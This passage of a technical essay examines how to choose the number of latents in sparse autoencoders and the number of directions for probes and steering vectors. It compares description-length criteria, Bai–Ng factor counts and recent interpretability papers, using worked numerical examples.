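Doubling therefore pays only if it saves more than about 51 bits per token elsewhere. One way is to reduce the residuals. If they follow a normal distribution, and the sender transmits them much more precisely than their typical size, the saving is

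(N/2) log₂(old residual variance / new residual variance)

bits per token. With N = 4,096, a saving of 51 bits requires the residual variance to fall by 1.7%. An SAE that left 20% of the variance unexplained would have to leave less than 19.7% after doubling.

The required improvement depends heavily on how many tokens share the cost of the decoder.

| Tokens | Extra bits per token to name latents | Extra bits per token for the decoder | Required fall in residual variance |
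|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 1,074 | 32% |
| 3.5 million | 50 | 307 | 11% |
| 100 million | 50 | 11 | 2.0% |
| 1 billion | 50 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 10 billion | 50 | 0.1 | 1.7% |

The second row matters in practice. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* fits its dictionaries for one robot model on three to four million vectors each. With so little data, the decoder weights would account for most of the penalty for doubling the dictionary in this example. With a billion tokens, they would add more to the penalty than the names of the latents only if the dictionary had about 760,000 latents or more before doubling.

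A wider dictionary can also shorten the description by using fewer active latents. At 7 bits per value, each active latent takes 21 bits in the smaller dictionary and 22 in the larger. If the error stays the same, doubling the dictionary's size shortens the description once L0 falls from 50 to below about 47.7, or below about 47 with the more efficient code.

### How much error to tolerate

Ramírez and Sapiro did not have to choose a tolerance, because digital images record brightness in whole steps and their method reproduces every pixel exactly. Activations have no such natural precision. Computers store them in 16 or 32 bits, but the last few digits probably matter little to what the network does, and sending them would take far more bits than sending the latents.

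The tolerance affects the size of the dictionary because better reconstruction saves bits only where the residual exceeds the tolerance. The 1.7% figure applies when the residual exceeds the tolerance in all 4,096 directions. The next table shows how the requirement changes when it does so in fewer directions. The table's values are for the case where the bits needed to encode the decoder are spread over a billion tokens and the residual stays well above the tolerance in the directions counted.

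| Directions where the residual exceeds the tolerance | Required fall in residual variance in those directions |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.8% |
| 400 | 16% |
| 100 | 51% |

If the residual is already within the tolerance everywhere, a better fit cannot justify a larger dictionary, and doubling the size is worthwhile only if it reduces L0 or the precision required for the values. Two researchers with the same activations could therefore choose very different sizes if one wants a more exact reconstruction.

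In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance by measuring how much variance the activations could lose before task performance dropped. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely and measured how well linear probes performed three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely changed until the rounding removed about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation could tolerate a loss of only about 10%. The right tolerance therefore depends on the task, even for one layer of one network. The test also relies on probes, so it may not show how much loss the rest of the network can tolerate.

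Another problem with a tolerance based on total variance is that massive activations in language models can let an SAE meet it by capturing little more than the first principal component. Ayonrinde and his coauthors also allow a limit on how much the reconstructions may worsen the model's predictions, which avoids this problem.

Fel and colleagues used description length to decide how many directions each dictionary entry should have. They trained 288 dictionaries with between 4,096 and 32,768 entries, some with single directions and others with blocks of up to 32 directions that switch on together. Reconstruction improved with more entries, more active entries and larger blocks, so reconstruction alone could not identify the best design. Their description length adds the bits for the active blocks, their values, the residual and a share of the dictionary. At the 20% tolerance, one of their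 three designs gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, and the best block size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. The minima were shallow, as they were for the image of boats, and Fel and colleagues advise relying on the direction of the effect rather than an exact block size.

### How to count the bits

Blocks do well partly because it takes few bits to specify which ones are active. Choosing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary SAE with the same number of directions would have to choose 48 latents out of 24,576, which takes 497 bits. An ordinary SAE could save some of those bits if its code recorded which latents usually occur together, so the preference for blocks depends partly on the code.

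The number of bits added by doubling the dictionary also depends on the code. The figure of 50 bits assumes that all latents are used equally often. If the new latents made up only 10% of those active on a typical token, an efficient code would give common latents shorter names, and the increase would fall to about 23 bits. At 1%, it would be about 4 bits. A code based on entropy therefore penalizes large dictionaries with many rare latents less than the formula L0 (B + log₂ M) does.

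*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses entropy to calculate an effective number of features, which gives less weight to rare ones. For example, if four latents accounted for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the total activation, the effective number would be 2.6. The paper describes a possible network with 1,000 interpretable features but an effective number of only 50, because most of the features are rarely active. The effective number can measure how evenly a trained dictionary's latents are used, but it would be a poor target for the dictionary's size, since a dictionary of 50 latents would miss most of the 1,000 features.

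Simpler codes are also common. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that exchange activations instead of text, and counts a fixed number of bits for each active latent's index and value. With 4,096 latents, each index takes 12 bits, so identifying 16 active latents takes 192 bits. Identifying them as an unordered set would take only 148 bits.

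Using relationships between latents can shorten the code further. Ayonrinde and his coauthors suggest, for example, sending a "bird" latent only when the "animal" latent is active. If 20% of tokens mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, this scheme takes 0.92 bits per token, while separate latents for birds and other animals take 0.94. The saving is small for one pair but could add up over thousands of latents, and it changes which dictionary has the shortest description.

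Researchers also disagree about whether to count the decoder. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the decoder as shared and leaves it out, measuring the amount of communication by the number of active latents, so extra width carries no penalty. This convention suits comparisons between SAEs of the same size, but it cannot determine the size, because a larger dictionary can always match a smaller one by leaving the extra latents unused.

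The shortest code might not use an SAE. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) trained a compression scheme for GPT-2's activations that preserved the model's perplexity with 150 bits per token, compared with 12,288 bits uncompressed. The SAE in the earlier example needed 1,405 bits and still lost 7% of the variance. The two figures come from different layers and different standards of accuracy, but the gap suggests that an SAE is far from the most compact description. Ayonrinde and his coauthors accept some extra length so that a person can understand each latent separately. Their criterion therefore compares only codes in which each latent contributes separately to the explanation.

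## Is there a true number of features for a dictionary to match?

Bai and Ng's criteria are consistent for r, the true number of factors, which exists whether or not anyone applies them. A criterion for the width of an SAE could be consistent in this sense only if a network's activations had a true number of features. Here M* denotes that number, and M denotes the width the researcher chooses.

Much of the evidence up to 2025 suggested that there was no true number of features, M*, because SAEs with different widths or random starting points learned different latents. According to a theory published in October 2026, M* does exist, and the SAEs learned different latents because they were far too small.

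### Error curves with no natural stopping point

If activations were built from M* features, the reconstruction error might fall until the dictionary had M* latents and then level off. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. They fitted the following formula to the error, measured as a share of the variance:

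error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln L0 − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln L0 ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln L0)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second sets a minimum that remains at any width. The next table gives values calculated from the formula.

| Latents | Error at L0 = 32 | Error at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 47% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1.05 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
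| No limit | 20% | 18% |

At an L0 of 128, each doubling of the dictionary's width reduces the first term by about 14%, regardless of the starting width, so the curve approaches its floor without a bend. A penalized criterion could still have a minimum on such a curve, but the penalty would determine its location, as with ICp2 on a smooth spectrum. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain the floor.

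But a smooth curve doesn't show that the number of features is unlimited. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models what happens when some features have several dimensions. In one regime, the SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents, because it uses many latents for the same feature. For example, suppose a feature takes values all around a circle and only one latent may be active at a time. Ten evenly spaced latents leave 3.2% of the variance unexplained, 20 leave 0.8% and 40 leave 0.2%, so the error keeps falling although there is only one feature. The paper's discussion of whether real SAEs are in this regime is only preliminary.

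### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Latents also change their meaning with the size of the dictionary, in three ways that researchers have named.

**Splitting** occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones. For example, a small SAE has one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE has separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64.

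**Absorption** leaves gaps in a general latent. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The general latent then does not activate on "short", because the specific latent's direction already includes "starts with S", so the SAE needs one fewer active latent.

**Hedging** occurs when a dictionary has too few latents to represent correlated features separately, so one latent mixes them. In an invented example, a tenth of texts mention a dog, half of those also mention a leash, and the rest of the texts mention neither. The network represents dogs and leashes with perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. A dictionary with a single latent along the dog direction would leave a third of the total squared length of the activations unexplained. Tilting the latent 32 degrees toward the leash direction reduces this to 13%, so training favors a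 "dog" latent that partly represents leashes.

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that splitting and absorption follow from the training objective, which adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. An optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. It therefore cannot contain both a "Labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that is active for every dog, even if the network represents both features.

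Because of the same penalty, latents keep splitting as the dictionary grows. If two perpendicular latents reconstruct an activation with values of 3 and 4, they add 7 to the penalized sum. A new latent pointing at that activation would add only 5. With enough latents, the best dictionary has one for every data point, or one per direction if several points lie in the same direction from the center.

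In Dorrell's analysis, adding latents stops helping at a finite dictionary width, once no activation's residual is longer than a threshold set by the penalty's weight. But that width depends on the weight and on how many different directions the data contain, so it reflects the dataset at least as much as the network.

Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations of the optimality condition among 14 million pairs of latents when the text resembled the training data, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A dictionary that is optimal for one kind of text may therefore not be optimal for another, even for the same network.

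### Latents that depend on width and random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE latents could serve as a network's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

The researchers tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by moving latents into them from larger ones, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some transferred latents reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others resembled latents already in the smaller SAE and increased its error unless the researchers removed those similar latents. Widening a dictionary therefore both adds new information and redescribes old information, and the number of latents doesn't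 show how much of each has occurred.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. A latent for Einstein broke down into directions including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and each shape, can describe every colored shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with one active. Both dictionaries are exact, so the choice between six and nine depends on sparsity. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

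The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, also affects its latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common way to measure this. Researchers pair the latents of two SAEs one to one and count a pair as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions exceeds 0.7. This threshold is demanding because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

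Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared dictionaries trained from different random seeds across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or format. In artificial data with known features, dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different latents.

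As with the rotation of factors, the dimension of the subspace may be well defined for these parts of a dictionary even though the number of latents is not.

### The atomic-feature theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a true dictionary can exist despite all this variation. Their theory rests on one postulate, that every activation is exactly a sum

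f(x) = A z(x)

where x is the input, A has M* columns of length one, and z(x) lists the strengths of the M* features. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. Peng and colleagues call the features atoms.

They prove that this dictionary is unique if the data are rich, which roughly means that any K atoms can occur together with strengths that vary independently. With such data, an exact dictionary of any size must use at least K latents for some inputs. If a dictionary uses at most k latents per input, its reconstructions lie in a finite number of k-dimensional subspaces, one for each choice of k latents. When k is below K, these subspaces cannot cover the K-dimensional region that K independently varying atoms fill.

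The harder part of the theorem is that an exact dictionary with fewer than M* entries must use at least 2K latents on some input. If K were 50, an exact dictionary one entry short of M* would need at least 100 active latents on some input. Under the postulate, M* is therefore the size of the smallest exact dictionary that always uses fewer than 2K latents.

The colored shapes seem to contradict the theorem because they fail the richness condition. If every color and shape always has strength 1, the data consist of nine points, and nine latents can describe them with one active at a time. If the strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could not reproduce both a faint blue with a strong square and a strong blue with a faint square. Any finite dataset also fails the richness condition, which is why Dorrell's dictionary can have one latent per data point. Whether M* is a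 useful idea for real networks depends partly on how freely their features' strengths vary.

Nobody expects an SAE to have M* latents, so Peng and colleagues also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small. Their recovery principle applies if an SAE has the right sparsity and an error within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(M) be the sum of these shares over all atoms rarer than the M most common ones. The dictionary then approximately recovers every atom for which

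p_i ≥ C × T(M)

where C is a constant that does not depend on M or M*. As the dictionary grows, T(M) shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition. The theorem assumes that no atom always accompanies another, but a second version allows parent and child features, such as "dog" and "Labrador", and recovers when each is active.

This second version seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that such pairs cannot coexist, but the two use different objectives. Dorrell penalizes the sum of the activations, so merging parent and child always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues allow K active latents without penalty, so merging the pair has no benefit if K is large enough.

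The recovery guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall as 1/rank², the theorem guarantees recovery of only a constant times √M atoms, where √M is 64 for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072. If the frequencies fall as 1/rank, as word frequencies roughly do, and there are a billion atoms, then T(131,072) is almost nine times the frequency of the most common atom, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless C is below about 0.11. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover far more atoms in simulations, so training probably achieves more than the theorem guarantees.

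### Tests on widths from 512 to 131,072

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs of nine widths, each double the last, on the vectors of 90 million texts.

At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 at all five larger widths. Matching latents by when they were active instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents mostly respond to rare details. The larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, whereas when the texts were clustered, every cluster shrank as the number of clusters grew.

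SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared latents. At a width of 16,384, between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components. But principal components are a weak baseline here. When neighboring eigenvalues are nearly equal, as in a smooth spectrum, small changes in the data can rotate the components even if the space they span barely changes.

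The third prediction is that a general feature lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases of this among the Gemini SAEs. The next table shows the share of inputs that activated the "starts with a" latent, grouped by the inputs' first two letters.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
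| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing cases. Each latent's direction mixed its specific prefix with the general "a" direction, a mixture that Peng and colleagues call a molecule. In the largest dictionary, the general and specific directions were separate again. On their account, latents like "Einstein" may also be molecules, produced by dictionaries with too few latents or too low an L0.

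These results are evidence against the view that wider dictionaries simply split features ever more finely, but they are weaker evidence that atoms exist. The theory's constants are unknown, so a match rate of 50% or 90% would also have fitted it. About 30% of the latents at a width of 4,096 did not persist. The two embedding models might share atoms if both represent the same concepts, and about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in their largest dictionaries matched at a correlation of 0.7. Embedding models also compress a whole text into one vector, and Peng and colleagues call testing residual streams a natural next step.

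### What a width criterion could estimate if M* is very large

If the theory is right and M* is far above any width that researchers can train, the best possible error would keep falling over the whole range of widths. A criterion that was consistent for M* would then have to select the largest width tested, just as ICp2 returns kmax when the true number of factors is higher. This result would show that the search was too narrow, but it would give little information about M*.

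A dictionary smaller than M* would still be useful, because its common latents could be genuine atoms. The choice of width would then depend on how rare the features of interest are. A researcher studying a concept that appears in one text in a million needs a much wider dictionary than one studying punctuation.

The number of latents that persist at larger widths is a more realistic target than M*. It is about 2,970 for the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents. This number depends on the matching threshold and on which larger widths the researcher trains, and it can't be computed for the largest dictionary because there is no larger one to compare it with. Like a count of strong factors, it includes the features that are easiest to reproduce and leaves out an unknown number of weaker ones.

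The theory also suggests that M* might be visible as the width beyond which the error at the correct L0 stops improving, because extra latents would have no new atoms to represent. The published results show no sign of this. Peng and colleagues tested three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), and recovery was best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072, the two largest they trained.

### Why width cannot be chosen apart from L0

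A dictionary of the right size can still learn the wrong latents if its L0, the number of latents active at once, is wrong. In the dog and leash example, a dictionary with two latents can represent both features correctly if both latents can be active together. If only one can be active, the latents "dog" and "leash" can't fully reconstruct any text that mentions a leash, because the dog is always present too. The latents "dog" and "dog with leash" reconstruct every text exactly, so training favors "dog with leash" over the true feature, "leash".

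In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied this in artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, 11 of which were active on average. An SAE with 50 latents learned the true features when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

The incorrect dictionary also reconstructed the data better, with a mean squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. Both dictionaries have 50 latents and the same L0, so a criterion that adds a penalty based on those two numbers to the error penalizes them equally and selects the incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simple case that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum.

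The right L0 changes with the width. With only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the SAE's best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0, the latents were imperfect because of hedging. Dictionaries of different widths compared at a fixed L0 are therefore wrong to different degrees.

This may explain some of the splitting that researchers have attributed to width. Peng and colleagues raised L0 from 32 in their smallest dictionaries to 128 in their largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the larger L0, the temporary loss of the "a" latent no longer occurred.

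Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 for a given width by measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so this average should be lowest when mixing is least. In the artificial data, its minimum was at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and probes using a few latents worked best near that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. Selecting by description length does not determine the right L0 either, because that method compares SAEs with roughly equal error, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error.

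### Artificial data with a known number of features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger set of artificial activations, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only when its parent is. Features are also correlated in other ways, and a few are far more common than the rest.

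They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the true number of features, because they expect SAEs for real language models to have too few latents as well. They tested five kinds of SAE at a range of L0 values. Their main measure pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosines over the matched pairs only, so a dictionary of 4,096 perfect latents would get a perfect score despite missing three quarters of the features.

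None of the five kinds of SAE recovered the features perfectly, even though the data satisfied their assumptions. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, had the best latents but poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select active latents one after another, lowered the error by exploiting the overlap between directions without learning the true features. Ranking dictionaries by reconstruction error can therefore favor the wrong kind of SAE as well as the wrong L0.

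Researchers could use this benchmark to test any proposed width criterion directly. They could train dictionaries with, say, 4,096 to 65,536 latents, tune L0 separately at each width, and check whether the criterion selects 16,384. A criterion that failed this test would be unlikely to work on a real network, where the features are unknown and may not be linear directions.

When the true features are unknown, researchers rely on indirect measures of quality, which may be too noisy for choosing between similar widths. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from random variation, four of which measured reconstruction. Two other measures got worse as training progressed. The variants differed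 in their number of nested dictionaries, not in total width, but the same noise would affect a comparison of neighboring widths.

### Counting active and interpretable latents

A simpler idea is to train a very wide dictionary and count the active latents. If the surplus latents in an SAE with far more than M* latents stayed inactive, the number of active latents would estimate M*.

The number of active latents depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active in the last 10 million tokens. When they took no steps to prevent this, up to 90% of latents were dead. With two changes to the training procedure, only 7% were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents, which left about 15 million in use. They cite an earlier SAE by other researchers in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The earlier SAE was wider but had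 fewer live latents, although the two SAEs were trained on different models with different methods.

The same is true when the model and the width are fixed. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, their ScopeSAE method chooses the layer that most affects the prediction. RouteSAE also draws on several layers.

| Type of SAE | Latents active at least once | Latents counted as interpretable |
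|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 29.0% | – |
| TopK | 97.0% | 2,916 |
| RouteSAE | 99.7% | 2,784 |
| ScopeSAE | 99.8% | 5,319 |

The ReLU and TopK SAEs used the same layer, but about 4,750 latents were active in one and 15,900 in the other. The counts of interpretable latents also depend on a convention. Zeng and colleagues count a latent as interpretable if it has activations above 15 and at least four active contexts, without first checking whether those contexts have something in common. They had GPT-4o score the meaning of only 100 latents per method.

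Good interpretability scores are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Within the GPT-4 family, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error at an L0 of 32, and that their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Larger models may represent more features, or their activations may be harder to compress into 32 latents. We can't tell which from the error curves. Either way, a width that works for a small model is a poor guide to the width a larger one needs.

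## How many directions does a probe or a steering intervention need?

A probe or a steering vector targets one property the researcher chose in advance, so one direction is often enough and a dozen is a lot. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary, by contrast, should cover everything a layer represents. Probes and steering vectors are also usually fitted to a few hundred labeled examples instead of a million tokens. Bai and Ng designed their criteria to count a few factors, so the criteria are better suited to this problem than to choosing a dictionary's width. The criteria's main weakness here is that they ignore the labels.

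### How researchers find directions for a named property

Most methods start from contrasting examples, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) include the common methods in EasySteer, a software package for steering. The simplest is the difference of means, the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

A second method subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and takes the leading principal component of the differences. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so EasySteer points it toward the positive examples. Taking more than one component gives a subspace.

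Researchers can also count directions by probing repeatedly. They train a linear probe, remove its direction from every activation, train a new probe on what remains, and count the rounds until accuracy on held-out examples falls to chance. Training accuracy is uninformative here because, with 400 activations of 4,096 coordinates each, a probe can normally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The rounds can outnumber the true directions. If a property has one direction and the probe's estimate is 25 degrees off, removing the estimate leaves 18% of the squared difference between the classes, which a probe trained on new examples may find.

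Subspace steering learns several directions together from their effect on the model's output. In LoReFT, one of EasySteer's methods, the edited activation is

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where h is the original activation and the r rows of R define the subspace. The edit replaces the activation's r coordinates in that subspace with new values, Wh + b. With r = 4 and 4,096 coordinates, the method has 32,772 parameters to learn. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead swaps the part of the activation that lies in a subspace between two examples. It adjusts the subspace until the swap changes the output as intended.

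### How researchers choose the number now

A probe or steering intervention uses one direction by default. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose between tools, such as a calendar or a weather service. They averaged the activations from two or three requests for each tool, then subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering direction. So few examples don't give a useful spectrum of eigenvalues for choosing the number of directions.

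Keeping enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance works badly on small samples. If a table with 200 rows and 4,096 columns contains only independent noise, explaining 90% of the variance takes about 170 of the 200 possible components.

Held-out accuracy is a better guide. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets. For probes based on principal components, they tried ten different numbers of components and kept the one that did best on validation data.

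*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses a similar rule to choose SAE latents in an image model. It selects the smallest number of latents, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe with all of them. This target can be too easy when the classes are unbalanced. If 80% of image patches don't show the concept, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 80% of the time. If the full probe scores 84%, the target is 79.8%, and a probe with one useless latent would reach it.

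### The spectrum of 200 paired differences

Suppose a researcher collects 200 independent paired differences from a model with 4,096 coordinates, with independent noise of variance σ² in every coordinate. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a network.

Noise alone would produce 200 nonzero eigenvalues, from about 12σ² to a noise edge of 30.5σ². ICp2's penalty is (4,296/819,200) × ln 200 = 0.0278, so a component must explain at least 2.74% of the remaining variance to be counted. If that variance is close to the noise total of 4,096σ², the cutoff is about 112σ².

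| Rule | Sample eigenvalue required | Signal-to-noise ratio s | Angle between estimated and true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise edge | 30.5σ² | 4.5 | 90° |
| Gavish–Donoho threshold | 46.4σ² | 24 | 44° |
| ICp2 | 112σ² | 91 | 26° |

With 200 pairs, ICp2's cutoff is 3.7 times the noise edge, compared with more than seven times in the earlier million-token table. The directions it drops are also less useful, because any direction below the cutoff has an expected error of at least 26 degrees. In the million-token table, ICp2 excluded directions that were estimated to within a few degrees.

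Adding examples also helps more than it did there, because the data now have fewer rows than columns. The last column of the next table shows how long a difference vector shared by every pair must be for ICp2 to keep it. For comparison, the noise in a single pair has a length of about 64σ.

| Pairs | Noise edge | ICp2 cutoff | Shortest shared difference that ICp2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 101σ² | 312σ² | 15σ |
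| 200 | 30.5σ² | 112σ² | 9.5σ |
| 1,000 | 9.1σ² | 35σ² | 5.5σ |

Bai and Ng simulated tables of almost this shape, with 100 rows and 4,000 columns. When the noise was well behaved, all four of their recommended criteria found the right number of factors, whether it was one, three or five. The factors were strong, with s of about 800 or more, so the simulation shows that the criteria can handle this shape but doesn't test whether they find weak directions. Their suggested kmax also makes sense here, because for 200 rows it is 8 or 9, near the top of the range researchers expect.

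The assumption of equal, independent noise is unrealistic because pairs about different subjects differ in ways that affect many coordinates together. If the noise had a smooth spectrum, with eigenvalues proportional to 1/rank, ICp2 would select about seven factors from 200 pairs that had nothing in common. Parallel analysis with shuffled entries would also overcount. A count of seven is therefore weak evidence that a property has seven directions.

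### Centering, repeated templates and shared wording

Bai and Ng subtracted each column's mean before looking for factors. When the data are differences between paired activations, this removes the difference of means, which is usually the direction the researcher wants. If a property makes every pair differ by the same vector, the count would be one without centering and zero with it.

Software can hide this choice. One version of principal components in EasySteer subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations, which preserves the shared difference. Another applies principal components directly to the differences within pairs. If the routine subtracts column means first, as most do, the leading component describes how the pairs differ from one another rather than what they have in common.

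The midpoint version also creates two mirror-image rows per pair. Counting these as 400 separate rows lowers ICp2's cutoff from 2.74% of the variance to 1.63% without adding any information, so T should be the number of pairs.

If the researcher instead skips the pairing, pools all 400 activations and subtracts the overall mean, the property remains as a factor, but so does the variation between topics. The truth directions that accounted for 0.5% to 1% of activation variance would fall below the 1.63% cutoff.

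Repeated templates add extra factors. Suppose ten templates supply 20 pairs each, and each template adds its own difference vector, at right angles to the others. Vectors longer than about 7σ would put ten extra eigenvalues above the noise edge. ICp2 would count all ten if the vectors were about 32σ long, which is half the length of the noise in one pair, and kmax were high enough.

Duplicate rows are a worse problem. If the 200 rows were 20 distinct pairs of pure noise, each entered ten times, the table would have only 20 nonzero eigenvalues, and each would explain at least 4% of the variance, so ICp2 would return kmax for any kmax up to 20.

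The subtraction largely cancels wording that both members of a pair share, but not wording that accompanies the property. If correct answers tend to be longer, length becomes part of the estimated direction, and changing the number of factors cannot separate it from correctness. Wu and colleagues found a related problem when reading tool choice from activations. A text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did, so accuracy alone could not show that the activations encoded the model's choice rather than just the topic.

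### The number of factors and the number that predict

The main objection to using these criteria for probes follows from Bai and Ng's discussion of earlier work by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, who chose the number of factors that best forecast a single series, y. Bai and Ng point out that this may not be the number of factors in the table X, because a factor can affect the whole table and still be useless for predicting y. They were defending their choice to estimate the number of factors in X, but their argument also implies that a researcher who wants to predict y has no reason to want every factor in X.

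In a table of paired differences, reversing a pair's labels changes the sign of its row but leaves every eigenvalue of the uncentered table the same. ICp2 would therefore return the same count if the labels "correct" and "incorrect" had been assigned at random within each pair. To test whether the pairs share a direction that follows the labels, a researcher can reverse randomly chosen pairs many times and check whether the original difference of means is longer than nearly all the reshuffled ones. This test preserves the correlations between coordinates.

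Brownlees, Guðmundsson and Wang (2026), in *Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization for Principal Component Regression*, analyze predictions from the first K principal components. Under their assumptions, the extra error relative to the best linear predictor comes from losing whatever the dropped components would have predicted and from estimation error, which is of order K ln(T)/T for T examples when the factors are strong. Ignoring constants, each component adds about 0.026 to the estimation error with 200 examples and 0.000014 with a million. A component with a large eigenvalue that is unrelated to the target y therefore adds error without improving the prediction, and the added error is substantial when there are few examples.

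Supervised methods use the labels to choose the directions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations of 11 language models distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They used partial least squares, which finds directions that covary with the label rather than directions with high variance. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, every model did best with two to eight directions and worse with more. The AUROC for GPT-2 fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32.

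The best number in such a test depends partly on the number of labels, because more labels would make each extra direction easier to estimate. It is also larger than the number of directions the final decision uses. Inside the subspace, Cho and colleagues could classify an answer by whether it lay closer to the average correct or the average incorrect activation. The boundary between the two is flat, so the classification depends on only one direction. The difference of means in the full activation space scored between 0.72 and 0.91 across models, and partial least squares added 0.057 on average. The other directions may mainly help to estimate that one direction more accurately.

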